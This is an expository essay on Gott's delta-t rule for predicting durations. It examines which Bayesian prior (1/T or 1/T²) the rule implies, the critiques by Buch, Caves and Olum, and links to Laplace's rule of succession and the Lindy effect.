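# Gott's delta-t rule as a Bayesian inference, and the prior it implies

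## Gott's rule and its derivation from a 1/T prior

Gott's rule estimates how much longer something will last using only how long it has already lasted. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* in May 1993 and has since applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway musicals, political leaders and the human species. The rule gives anything a one-in-two chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted so far, and a one-in-three chance of lasting at least twice as long again. Gott derived it from the premise that observers have no reason to think they are observing at a special moment. Critics replied that this premise cannot yield a forecast without a further assumption about how long such things were likely to last in the first place. Much of the later debate therefore treats the rule as a Bayesian inference, which revises prior probabilities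 in the light of evidence, and is about which prior probabilities the rule needs.

### The delta-t argument

Write T for the total duration of some process, t_p for its present age and t_f for its future duration, so that T = t_p + t_f. An observer comes across the process while it is running. Gott's 1993 article, as quoted in Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), starts from the premise that if nothing is special about the present moment, we should expect it to fall at random between the beginning and the end. Under this random-position assumption, given T, the present age is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T. Gott presents the assumption as the Copernican principle (the idea that we occupy no privileged place) extended from space to time.

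The rest is algebra, and Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a critique by a physicist who has argued against the rule for years, gets through it in a few lines. Take any fraction X between 0 and 1. Under the random-position assumption, the chance that the process has used up no more than a fraction X of its life is X itself:

P(t_p ≤ X·T) = X

The inequality t_p ≤ X·T is the same condition as T ≥ t_p/X. Subtract t_p from both sides and it becomes t_f ≥ (1/X − 1)·t_p. Now call the multiplier Y, so that Y = 1/X − 1 and X = 1/(1+Y). The result is Gott's rule:

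P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p) = 1/(1+Y)

By subtraction, the chance that t_f lies between a·t_p and b·t_p is 1/(1+a) − 1/(1+b). With a = 1/39 and b = 39 this is 39/40 − 1/40 = 0.95, which gives the 95% interval that Gott usually quotes, from t_p/39 to 39·t_p. The number 39 comes from leaving out one fortieth of the process's life at each end, since an observer who arrives one fortieth of the way through has 39 times the elapsed time still to come.

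Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He assumed that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, rather than the middle 95%, so a = 1/3 and b = 3, and the interval ran from 2⅔ to 24 more years. Gott recalled in *New Scientist* in 1997 that he told a friend this forecast before leaving. The Wall came down in November 1989, twenty years later. This is weak evidence for the rule, since a forecast with even odds comes true half the time.

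Gott takes the human species to be 200,000 years old. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives the limits of his 95% interval, so with 95% probability our species will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, finds it sobering that the implied total lifespan, 205,000 to 8 million years, resembles those of other species: *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, and mammal species average 2 million. But the upper limit on our future is 1,521 times the lower one, so the interval would overlap with a great many estimates.

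The rule's predictions also depend on the scale used to measure duration. Bostrom argues that for our species one should count births instead of years, because most people so far have lived late in human history, when the population was large. Some 60 billion past births give a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births to come. If the population settles at 12 billion people who each live 80 years, there are 150 million births a year, and 180 billion more births (three times the past number) take 1,200 years. Under the rule, the chance that humanity ends within that time is 75% if duration is measured in births, but about 0.6% if it is measured in calendar years. The assumption of a random position is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified.

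### The step that Buch found missing

In 1994 *Nature* printed a letter from P. Buch criticising the argument, together with a reply by Gott. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) summarises both. Buch mainly objects to the step from the first displayed equation above to the second. The first is a statement about t_p when T is fixed, but applying the rule to the Berlin Wall requires a statement about T when t_p is fixed at eight years. The algebra shows that the two inequalities describe the same event, but not that the event still has the same probability once the observer has learned the age.

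The *prior* is what one believes before seeing the evidence, the *likelihood* is how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and the *posterior* is what one should believe afterwards. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Gott illustrates this with two urns, an example he adapts from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random and draw ball number 7. The likelihoods are 1/10 and 1/1,000, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 that you have the small urn. If the prior odds had instead been 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large urn, the same draw would leave posterior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the large urn.

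Durations work the same way. Suppose that someone in 1961 expected the Wall to last either 10 or 100 years, with equal probability. A visitor who arrives at a random point in the Wall's life has a one-in-two chance of being in the first half of it, whichever lifetime is correct. But the visitor then learns that the Wall is eight years old, and a randomly timed visit is ten times as likely to fall at that age for a 10-year wall as for a 100-year one. The posterior probability of 100 years is therefore 1/11. The chance that the Wall will at least double its age is also 1/11, because only a 100-year wall would reach 16. At an age of 20 years that chance would have been 1, because a 10-year wall would already be gone. Averaged over all the ages at which the visitor might have arrived, the chance is again one half.

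Caves proves the general version. If an observer knows that a process is running but not how old it is, 1/(1+Y) is correct whatever the prior. Once the observer knows the age, the answer depends on the prior. This limits what Gott's tests can establish. Gott checked the 95% interval on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his article appeared. By July 2003 it had been right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided. The random-position assumption predicts a success rate near 95% across a whole sample of new and long-serving leaders. Such a rate does not show whether 95% is the right figure for a leader whose time in office is known.

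### Supplying the prior

To repair the argument, Buch suggested keeping the random-position assumption as the likelihood and adding a prior for the total duration T proportional to 1/T, and Gott accepted this. Statisticians often call it the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys. Under this prior, the weight between any two durations depends only on their ratio, so 1 to 10 years gets as much weight as 10 to 100 years or 100 to 1,000. The prior is attractive because it singles out no time scale, so its form stays the same when the units change from minutes to years.

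The likelihood of finding the process at age t_p is 1/T when T is at least t_p. It is zero when T is smaller, since nothing can be older than its own total duration. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

(1/T) × (1/T) = 1/T², for T ≥ t_p

To turn this into a probability density, divide by its total weight. The integral of 1/T² from t_p to infinity is 1/t_p, so the posterior density is t_p/T². The chance that the process lasts at least Y·t_p longer is the chance that T is at least (1+Y)·t_p. Integrating the posterior from that point upwards gives

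t_p / ((1+Y)·t_p) = 1/(1+Y)

This is Gott's rule again, now stated for a process of known age. The Berlin Wall provides a check. It was 8 years old in 1969, so the posterior for its total duration T, in years, is 8/T², and the 50% interval runs from 10.67 to 32 years. The probability that T falls in this interval is 8/10.67 − 8/32 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the stated 50%.

A different prior gives a different forecast. If the prior is spread evenly over all durations up to 800 years and the likelihood stays the same, the eight-year-old Wall has an 85% chance of doubling its age instead of 50%. So the rule implies a prior, even though the delta-t argument is stated without one. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, who defend Gott in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), also observe that his argument leaves no room for anyone's personal prior. They add that the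 rule can therefore be more optimistic than a person's own view. Someone who thinks intelligent life on Earth has almost no chance of lasting more than a million years in total would have to raise that chance to one in five on adopting the rule.

### The objection that the prior is improper

The 1/T prior is improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite and cannot be scaled to add up to 1, as a probability distribution must. Each factor of ten in duration contributes the same weight, about 2.3, and there are infinitely many factors of ten toward both shorter and longer durations. The prior can't literally describe anyone's beliefs, because any finite range of durations, such as one year to a hundred, has a vanishing share of the infinite total. For this reason, Buch concluded that Gott's rule was unreasonable.

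Gott replied in 1994 that an improper prior does no harm when the posterior is proper, and that 1/T is "the appropriate vague Bayesian prior" for someone who knows nothing about the size of the duration. Even Caves agrees with the first point. The integral of the 1/T prior diverges at both short and long durations. Learning the present age rules out durations below t_p, and the extra factor of 1/T from the likelihood makes the posterior fall fast enough at long durations for its integral to be finite. Not every improper prior leads to a proper posterior. With the same likelihood, a flat prior over all durations gives a posterior proportional to 1/T, whose integral is still infinite, so it yields no forecast.

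Monton and Kierland also think the objection fails. Besides noting that the posterior is proper, they cite the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's axioms, in which every probability that represents an opinion is conditional on something, so the prior never has to stand alone as a distribution. They acknowledge that the matter is controversial and name Colin Howson and Peter Urbach as dissenters. They add, more practically, that people's real priors usually have an upper limit (for anything on Earth, the lifetime of the Sun would do), and a prior with an upper limit is normally proper.

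Cutting the 1/T prior off at 8,000 years lowers the Wall's chance of doubling its age from 50% to 49.95%, and cutting it off at 80 years lowers the chance to 44%. A lower cut-off makes no difference if it is below the present age. Impropriety by itself therefore seems a minor defect as long as the upper cut-off is far above the present age. It is harder to explain why the prior should have the 1/T shape.

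Gott's case for the 1/T prior is weaker. He argues that any intelligent observer could adopt it, and that if all of them did, a poll would find their forecasts right as often as the Copernican principle requires. Monton and Kierland find this circular as independent support for the delta-t argument, because only someone who already accepts the principle would count agreement with it in the prior's favor. By their account, the philosopher Elliott Sober goes further and refuses to forecast at all without data on how long things of a kind last, holding that one should collect the data instead.

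Monton and Kierland respond to Sober by describing a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers run. One geyser has been shooting for minutes, according to the clock beside it, and another for years. The visitor would be astonished if the second stopped just then, but would think little of it if the first did. Monton and Kierland grant that Sober's agnosticism is coherent, but find it hard to maintain in front of the geysers. The example supports the view that age is informative, but it can't establish that a geyser's chance of doubling its current age is exactly one half.

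Buch's second objection was based on radioactive decay. An atom with a known decay rate doesn't age, so how long it has already survived has no bearing on how much longer it will last, contrary to the rule. Gott conceded this and replied that his method is for unknown rates. If the unknown rate λ has a prior proportional to 1/λ, then averaging the exponential density λe^(−λT) over that prior gives the integral of e^(−λT) over λ, which is 1/T, the same prior as before. Caves remarks that the resulting distribution is no longer an exponential decay. That is true, and it is also why age becomes informative, since a process that has already lasted a long time probably has a slow rate.

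### A second look, and survival without end

In an earlier paper, *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and the philosopher Sherri Roush were much more hostile. They argued that Gott's predictions are weaker than they appear, that some versions of the argument conflict with Bayesian conditionalization, that Gott is not justified in assuming the human race will not last forever, and that the argument refutes itself.

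Conditionalization is the requirement that today's posterior serve as tomorrow's prior. Gott's rule looks as if it might violate this, because each use of it starts again from 1/T. In their 2006 paper Monton and Kierland test the point on a geyser that has been shooting for 10 minutes. Apply the rule at that moment, then suppose the geyser is still going at minute 20 and rule out everything earlier:

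| The geyser stops | Probability at age 10 | After it survives to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| before minute 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| between minutes 20 and 20.51 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| between minutes 20.51 and 800 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| after minute 800 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

Someone who first sees the geyser when it is 20 minutes old would give it a 95% chance of lasting between 20/39 of a minute and 780 minutes more. This matches the third row, so the two methods agree. The same is true for any pair of ages, because ruling out durations below 20 minutes turns the posterior 10/T² into 20/T², which is what the rule gives when applied afresh.

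The agreement depends on what the second look counts as. The observer who waited ten minutes has learned only that the geyser survived, and survival to minute 20 has probability 1 for every total duration of 20 minutes or more. If one treated the second look as a new arrival at a random moment, another factor of 1/T would come in. The posterior would fall off as 1/T³, and the chance of reaching minute 40 would be one quarter instead of one half. But there was only one random arrival, so the factor belongs in the calculation once. (Caves would leave it out even the first time, which makes the prior behind the rule 1/T² instead of 1/T.)

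The objection about endless survival is harder to dismiss. As Y grows, 1/(1+Y) shrinks to zero, so the rule gives no probability to a process that never ends. Gott has defended this with the musical *Cats*, which advertised itself as running "now and forever". If it ran forever, nearly all its audiences would see it at an age close to that of the universe. In 1993 it was 3,885 days old and had 2,663 days left to run. In an endless run, an audience that early would have been very unusual.

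In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of finding a process at any given age is 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows without limit. This would rule out endless survival even if the prior gave it a fair chance. But no uniform probability distribution exists over an endless stretch of time, so the random-position assumption has no clear meaning for a process that never ends. Gott's reasoning works for any finite duration, however long, but to reject an infinite one he has to treat it as the limit of finite ones, and someone who seriously believes in endless survival need not accept that step.

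In January 2005, Monton added a comment to the online record of his paper with Roush, saying "I now think that Gott's argument is mostly right". He limited this to cases where one has no other information about how long the thing will last.

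## The dispute over whether the prior is 1/T or 1/T²

Gott took the 1/T prior from Buch's letter and did little to justify its shape. Monton and Kierland think the best argument for it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) starts from a requirement few people would reject, that anyone with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. For someone who has no idea of the time scale, this requirement is enough to determine the prior.

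### Jaynes's argument from a change of units

Write w(T) for the prior density of the total duration. A change of unit multiplies every duration by a constant α (60, for a change from hours to minutes). The weight between two given durations can't depend on the unit. In the new unit the same weight covers an interval α times as long, so the density there is w(T)/α. But someone who knows no time scale knows exactly as much about the number of minutes as about the number of hours. By Jaynes's requirement the two densities must be the same function, and so

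w(αT) = w(T)/α

for every positive α. Setting T = 1 gives w(α) = w(1)/α, which means that w is proportional to 1/T. Every factor of ten then has equal weight, since the integral of 1/T from a to 10a is the natural logarithm of 10 whatever a is.

Monton and Kierland use their geyser example again to illustrate the scale-invariance requirement. Suppose you make a forecast in minutes, then find that you misread the stopwatch, which counts years. Your forecast is scale-invariant if you would keep the numbers and change only the unit.

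A forecast can also pass that test with a prior other than 1/T. Combining a prior proportional to 1/T^k, for any positive k, with the random-position likelihood gives a chance of 1/(1+Y)^k of lasting at least Y·t_p longer, whatever the unit of time. Gott's rule is the case k = 1, which gives a one-half chance of doubling the present age. With k = 2, the chance is a quarter. Requiring scale-free forecasts therefore does not determine the exponent. Jaynes's equation sets the exponent to 1 by requiring the prior weights, as well as the forecasts, to be the same in every unit.

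### Whether any prior can express ignorance

Norton (2010), a philosopher of science, rejects the whole project in *Cosmic Confusions*, arguing that probabilities can't distinguish having no evidence for a hypothesis from having evidence against it. Because probabilities must add up to 1, spreading them over many possibilities makes each one improbable, and an improbable hypothesis is one we have reason to doubt. The 1/T prior illustrates the problem. Gott has suggested cutting it off at 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. With that cutoff, as Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the prior chance of the Berlin Wall lasting between one year and 100,000 years is one in a million, which is lower than anyone who watched the Wall go up would have put it.

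Norton replaces probabilities with an equal degree of support for every possibility that the evidence leaves open. He derives this result for durations by assuming that we don't know which clock to use. We could measure time in years, births or something else, and a suitable change of clock turns any finite future interval into any other. If all clocks deserve equal treatment, all finite intervals deserve equal support. The claim that the Wall will fall within the next second would then have as much support as the claim that it will fall within the next thousand years, and nobody could plan or bet on that basis.

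Jaynes's answer to such demands was that no prior can keep its form under every change of variable, and that we shouldn't want one to. A prior has to keep its form only under changes that leave our information the same. Someone who asks how many years a wall will stand may know how time is measured without knowing the scale of the wall's lifetime. Jaynes responded to the complaint that nobody is ever completely ignorant by comparing complete ignorance to zero in arithmetic, a limiting case that the theory can't do without.

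Norton also argues that a posterior which treats all units alike must be proportional to 1/T, and so can't integrate to 1. This doesn't follow, because Gott's posterior, t_p/T², integrates to 1 and also keeps its form when the unit changes, since the change rescales both the present age t_p and the total duration T.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin 2018) keeps the rules of probability but replaces the single prior with the set of all priors of the form 1/T^γ with γ greater than 1. A forecast is accepted only if it holds under every prior in the set. Benétreau-Dupin argues that the 95% upper limit on T grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so an ignorant person can make no forecast. But with the random-position likelihood, the limit is 20^(1/γ) times the present age, which never exceeds Gott's own limit of 20 times. The limit would grow without bound if the posterior were just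 the prior with the short durations removed. It would then be 20^(1/(γ−1)) times the present age, or about ten trillion times for γ = 1.1. Whether the set of priors blocks Gott's forecast therefore depends on the likelihood's factor of 1/T, the factor Caves disputes.

### Length bias and its cancellation

Caves accepts Jaynes's reasoning but thinks that Buch and Gott applied it to the wrong calculation. Buch and Gott assume from the outset that the observer finds the process running. But if the moment of observation is not special, it will most likely fall before the process has begun or after it has ended. Caves therefore starts one stage earlier, before the observer knows whether the process is running.

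Suppose that the process is equally likely to start at any time within a very long period of length Δ, and that its duration doesn't depend on when it starts. For a process of duration T to be in progress when the observer looks, it must have started within the preceding time T. The chance of that is T/Δ, so a process that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to be running, an effect called length bias. An observer who finds the process in progress must therefore multiply the prior w(T) by T.

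The observer then learns the age. For a process in progress, Gott's random-position assumption is correct, and its likelihood divides by T:

[T·w(T)] × (1/T) = w(T), for T ≥ t_p

The two factors cancel, leaving only the evidence that the process has lasted at least t_p. The observer removes shorter durations from the prior and makes the rest add up to 1 by dividing it by the survival function at t_p, which is the prior probability of lasting at least that long.

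The earlier example of a wall that lasts either 10 or 100 years shows the cancellation. With the random-position likelihood alone, finding the wall at age eight cut the probability of 100 years from 1/2 to 1/11. But if builders have long put up equal numbers of both kinds, about ten times as many 100-year walls are standing at any moment, so finding a wall at all raises the probability of 100 years to 10/11. Learning that it is eight years old brings the probability back to 1/2. Counting gives the same answer, since every wall of either kind spends exactly one year at age eight.

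The same result follows without a random arrival. A Berliner who saw the Wall go up in 1961 and found it standing in 1969 has learned only that it lasted at least eight years. Caves argues that a visitor who learns the Wall's age should hold the same view as the Berliner, because the prior already includes everything either of them believes about a wall that survives eight years. He calls the factor of T "not optional" once one imagines a random arrival.

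Olum calls the factor of T the anthropic factor and tests it on radioactive decay, where the prior is not in dispute. A nucleus whose age equals the mean lifetime for its element has a 37% chance of lasting as long again. The random-position likelihood without the factor of T incorrectly gives 22%. Olum credits Buch's 1994 letter with raising this point too.

### The prior that Gott's rule then needs

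If the posterior is just the prior with the short durations removed, then Gott's posterior, t_p/T², must come from a prior proportional to 1/T². This prior gives much less weight to long durations than 1/T does. The range from 1 to 10 years gets ten times as much weight as the range from 10 to 100. The prior is also improper, but its weight is infinite only at short durations, which the present age rules out. Caves's derivation assumes that the mean duration is finite, and under 1/T² it is infinite, so one has to cut the prior off at some long duration and then move the cut-off further and further out.

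Caves finds that 1/T² can also be considered scale-free. If you know a process is running but can identify no time scale in its past or future, the joint density of t_p and t_f should keep its form when both are multiplied by α. Because this density is over two variables, the rescaling divides it by α², whereas a density over T alone would be divided by α. The prior must therefore satisfy w(αT) = w(T)/α², and only 1/T² does.

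Jaynes's argument gives 1/T when applied to the durations of all processes of a kind, and 1/T² when applied to the past and future of a process already under way. The 1/T² prior also implies a 1/T distribution for the durations of processes now in progress, because length bias multiplies 1/T² by T.

Broadway shows offer a rough check on which prior fits a particular group. Olum collected the running times of shows that opened there between June 1970 and May 1990. The numbers peaked at around 50 to 100 days and then fell, with a density close to 1/T^1.7 apart from a few very long runs. Under a 1/T distribution, as many shows would have run for 10 to 100 days as for 100 to 1,000. The observed density is nearer to 1/T², and Olum thinks this explains some of Gott's success with long-running shows. On this curve, a long-running show has about a 62% chance of doubling its age, compared with 50%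 under Gott's rule. The rule does worse with new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, whereas the figure in Olum's data was 78%.

### Known and unknown ages

Caves accepts that 1/(1+Y) is the right probability under any prior while the age is unknown. To show why this changes once the age is known, Caves draws a graph with present age, t_p, on the horizontal axis and future duration, t_f, on the vertical. All processes with the same total duration lie on a diagonal line, spread evenly along it, and t_f is at least Y·t_p on a fraction 1/(1+Y) of each diagonal. Gott's rule is therefore true of the graph as a whole. But learning the age puts the observer on a vertical line, which crosses each diagonal only once, and how the processes are spread along that line depends on the prior.

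His most extreme example has a single diagonal. Kidnappers lock you in a room and say that they will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room when it has run for 30 minutes. They drug you, and you wake after the timer has started. Before you read it, you are equally likely to be in either half of the 30 minutes, as the rule implies. Then you see that it reads 20 minutes. You know that exactly 10 minutes remain, but Gott's rule gives only a 2/3 chance of at least 10 more and an even chance of at least another 20. The time left would be at least half the time elapsed in two thirds of the moments at which you might have woken, but that fraction is not the probability for the moment at which you did wake.

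Gott wouldn't use his rule on a timer that he knew was set for 30 minutes. He told The New York Times in 2000 that the rule is useful "in cases where your prior information is weak". The example still weakens the delta-t argument, because the random-position assumption applies just as well when the duration is known. Any restriction to weak information therefore has to come from the prior.

Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, reaches a similar conclusion. We have records of our past but none of our future, so Lampton holds that we can't treat the present as a random point between the two, and that the argument has no predictive power. That last claim seems too strong. Having records does end the symmetry, as Caves's vertical line shows, but the age is still informative under a 1/T² prior. The asymmetry rules out only forecasts that would hold under every prior.

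### When an observer could not have looked too early or too late

Length bias arises because the observer might have found nothing. Bostrom made this point in 1997, before Caves, and turned it into a condition on Gott's method in *The Doomsday Argument*. The method is legitimate only if the period from which your moment of observation is drawn varies with the length of the process. Whether the Wall stood for ten years or a hundred, your visit must be drawn from exactly those years. Gott's trip to Berlin fails this test, since a tourist could have gone there in 1955 and found no wall. An archivist could pass it by choosing one wall from a list of all those ever built, and then a random day from the time that wall stood. Long-lasting walls are no more likely to be chosen from the list, so there is no factor of T to cancel the 1/T.

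In *How to Select Observers*, Garisto (2020) builds a general account on this difference, which he describes as one between *being* an observer and *picking* one. A prison has a small cellblock with two cells and a large one with six, all full. A prisoner who finds herself in a cell numbered 2 should think either block equally likely, because each contains one such cell. But if you pick at random between two urns holding two and six numbered balls, then draw a ball at random from that urn and get number 2, the probability that you picked the small urn is 3/4. Garisto concludes that early observers have no reason to expect an early end, unless one adds assumptions that he finds somewhat unreasonable. *Noonday argument*, another recent paper, draws a similar distinction and concludes that the doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves but can work for an external observer.

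The factor of T is a matter of counting for walls and nuclei, but the human species is a harder case. No human could have looked before our species began or after it ends, so Bostrom's condition seems to hold. Olum restores the missing factor of T with the self-indication assumption, a contested principle that treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom objects that a philosopher could then settle a dispute between two cosmological theories without an experiment, by favouring the one with a trillion times more observers. Olum is inclined to accept this, provided that the two theories were about equally likely before anyone counted observers.

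### Monton and Kierland's replies

Monton and Kierland reply to Caves and Olum that Gott need not apply his prior to all the processes that ever exist. He may apply it only to those now in progress, in which case it already includes the factor of T. They add that scale invariance is most natural for processes in progress, since both geysers in their park example are shooting when the visitor arrives, but that neither choice is rationally required.

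This reply works, and Caves's algebra supports it, because his 1/T² prior for all processes is the same as a 1/T prior for those in progress. But it commits Gott to reading 1/T as a prior for processes in progress. If the prior for all walls were 1/T, then removing the durations below eight years would leave a posterior still proportional to 1/T, which gives no forecast because its total weight is infinite. Cutting the prior off at 8,000 years would give the Wall a 90% chance of doubling its age, and that figure would approach 100% as the cut-off increased.

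They also object that uniform start times are an empirical assumption, which can be false. Sober raises the same objection to Gott in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, arguing that any assumption about how we come to sample a process has testable consequences. But the objection is weaker than it looks as an answer to Caves, because uneven start times change the length bias and the likelihood together, and the two still cancel. Suppose that people began building walls only 20 years ago. There are now twice as many 100-year walls standing as 10-year walls, instead of ten times as many. But the ages of the 100-year walls are spread over 20 years instead of 100, so the two kinds are still equally common at age eight.

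Caves does need his other assumption, that duration doesn't depend on the starting date. He concedes that the assumption fails for human lives, since someone born in Britain in the late twentieth century can expect to live longer than someone born there in 1800. It also fails in Monton and Kierland's most extreme case, a class whose members all exist now, because any member that began long ago must have lasted a long time.

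Their remaining objection is that we may be more likely to meet a process at some stages of its life than at others. This matters only if the chance of meeting it depends on when the process will end. If tourists prefer new walls, the effect at age eight is the same for 10-year and 100-year walls, so it cancels out of the calculation. But if audiences rush to see a musical in its final week, meeting a crowd is evidence that the end is near, and neither Gott's calculation nor Caves's applies without modification.

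Most of the disagreement over numbers therefore comes from using the prior to describe different groups of processes. The table gives the chance that an eight-year-old wall will reach age 16, first if the prior describes walls standing at a random moment and then if it describes all walls ever built.

| Prior for total duration | Describes walls now standing | Describes all walls |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T | 50% | no forecast |
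| 1/T² | 25% | 50% |
| Even up to 800 years | 85% | 99% |
| Exponential, mean 20 years | 44% | 67% |
| 10 or 100 years, equally likely | 9% | 50% |

Gott's 50% appears in the first column under 1/T and in the second under 1/T², so people who are ignorant of the time scale can use either pairing and get the same forecast. People who know something about how long walls last must use the column that fits their evidence. Records of demolished walls, short-lived and long-lived alike, belong in the second column. Results from a survey that picked walls standing at a random moment and followed each until it fell belong in the first, because the survey would have over-represented long-lasting walls.

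## Laplace's rule of succession, the sunrise problem and the German tank problem

Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that an unbroken run of outcomes will continue, using only the length of the run so far. Gott's rule also uses only past duration, but Laplace's starts from an explicit prior, which makes it easier to see what a forecast based on age alone must assume.

### An unbroken run and the sunrise

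*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace 1902, the English translation of an 1814 work) introduces the method with an urn that holds two balls, each black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and gets white both times. Laplace compares two equally likely hypotheses, that the urn holds one white ball or that it holds two. The draws have a probability of 1/4 under the first and 1 under the second, so the posterior probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5. The chance of a third white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10. When the chance of an event is completely unknown, Laplace treats all values from zero to one as equally probable.

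Write q for the chance that a run ends on any one trial, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The chance of surviving n trials is (1−q)^n, so the posterior density is (n+1)(1−q)^n, where the factor n+1 makes the total weight 1. Averaging the chance of surviving m more trials over this posterior gives

∫₀¹ (n+1)(1−q)^(n+m) dq = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

For a single further trial this is (n+1)/(n+2), the usual form of the rule. We can learn from past trials only because q is the same in every trial. Laplace remarks that if we change the coin at each throw, we learn nothing about the next throw from the earlier ones.

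Richard Price discussed the sunrise in his 1763 commentary on Bayes's essay, and Laplace later made it the best-known application of the rule. Laplace put the beginning of history 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. The same formula gives a probability of 1,826,214/3,652,427, just over one half, that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years, and about a one-in-six chance that it will fail to rise at least once in the next thousand years.

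Laplace didn't believe this himself. He immediately adds that the odds are far greater for someone who knows what regulates the days and seasons and sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". Sunrises all come from one rotating Earth, so they aren't separate trials, and anything that stopped the rotation tomorrow would probably stop it for good.

As m grows, (n+1)/(n+m+1) shrinks to zero, so the sun has zero probability of rising forever, however long the record of sunrises. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe this result as apparently counterintuitive and discuss an alternative that Haldane, a British scientist, proposed in 1932. The probability is zero because the prior gives no weight to the single value q = 0. If one puts half the prior weight there and spreads the rest evenly, n survivals raise the probability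 of an endless run to (n+1)/(n+2), which is the probability Laplace gave for one more day. Under Gott's random-position assumption, the same change would still leave the probability of an endless run at zero.

### How finely to divide time

The lifetime of a wall or a species does not divide into natural trials the way a run of sunrises divides into days. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Both want to know the chance that the next decade will also be quiet. One treats the decade as a single trial, so n = m = 1, and gets 2/3. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing each decade into N equal trials gives (N+1)/(2N+1).

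The seismologists disagree because they started from different priors. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade gives a quiet decade a prior probability of 1/2. A uniform prior on the chance per year gives it 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, and one on the chance per day gives it about 1 in 3,650. Each prior seems to express ignorance in its own unit, but the yearly and daily priors imply a strong expectation of earthquakes over a decade.

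Sevilla and Erdil credit Eric Neyman with the idea of dividing time ever more finely and taking the limit. Suppose that a process has lasted t_p, and cut that time into N equal slices. A further Y·t_p then contains YN slices, and Laplace's rule gives

(N+1)/(N+YN+1) → 1/(1+Y) as N grows

This is Gott's rule, reached without any observer who arrives at a random moment.

### The prior behind the limit

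The limit has a prior of its own, which a short calculation brings out. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a process still running ends now, and suppose that it is constant but unknown. In a short slice of length δ, the chance of ending is about λδ. A uniform prior on that chance is therefore close to a flat prior on λ for rates well below 1/δ, and as δ shrinks the flat range extends over all hazard rates. Given λ, the total duration has density λe^(−λT). Averaging this over the flat prior gives

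∫₀^∞ λe^(−λT) dλ = 1/T²

So the limit of Laplace's rule uses the same prior for total duration that Caves found behind Gott's rule, and the same evidence, that the process has survived to t_p. For a given λ, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−λt_p). The posterior density of λ is t_p·e^(−λt_p), and averaging the chance of lasting another Y·t_p over this density gives 1/(1+Y).

Sevilla and Erdil also derive 1/T² from a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones forever. A standard way of writing k in binary gives each program a weight of about 1/k². After a long run of zeros, the chance that the run continues for at least another Y times its current length is then 1/(1+Y). They have to assume that a one will eventually appear, because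 otherwise the program that prints only zeros gains more and more weight as the run continues.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend a prior proportional to 1/λ for the hazard rate, which keeps its form when the unit of time changes. Gott's reply to Buch showed that this implies a prior proportional to 1/T for total duration. But if survival is the only evidence, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λt_p)/λ, which has infinite weight near λ = 0. Their general formula then gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen, which they call absurd. To avoid this, they add one "virtual success", an imagined occurrence of the event. An occurrence multiplies the likelihood by λ, which cancels the 1/λ in the prior and leaves a posterior proportional to e^(−λt_p), the same as with the flat prior.

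The random-position assumption gives the same factor. If processes end at a constant rate λ, the ages of those running at a random moment have density λe^(−λt_p). An observer who arrives at random and learns the age therefore multiplies the prior by λe^(−λt_p), rather than by the probability of surviving to that age, e^(−λt_p). Sevilla and Erdil mention this equivalence in a footnote, for readers who think such an update is justified.

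Caves's objection also applies here. A process with hazard rate λ lasts 1/λ on average, so length bias makes low rates more common among running processes, in proportion to 1/λ. If the 1/λ prior describes all processes ever started, this bias cancels the virtual success and there is again no forecast. The virtual success is justified only if the prior describes processes already running. Someone who starts from the flat prior shouldn't add it, since the two together give 1/(1+Y)², or a one-in-four chance of reaching twice the present age.

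*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) studies the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. It shows that this tendency arises even when hazard rates are constant or increasing, as long as there is a probability distribution over their size, so things need not become sturdier with age. Under Gott's rule the estimated hazard rate at age t is 1/t, or 12.5% a year for an eight-year-old wall and 1.25% a year for an 80-year-old one. The estimate is lower for the older wall because a wall with a high hazard rate would probably not have lasted that long.

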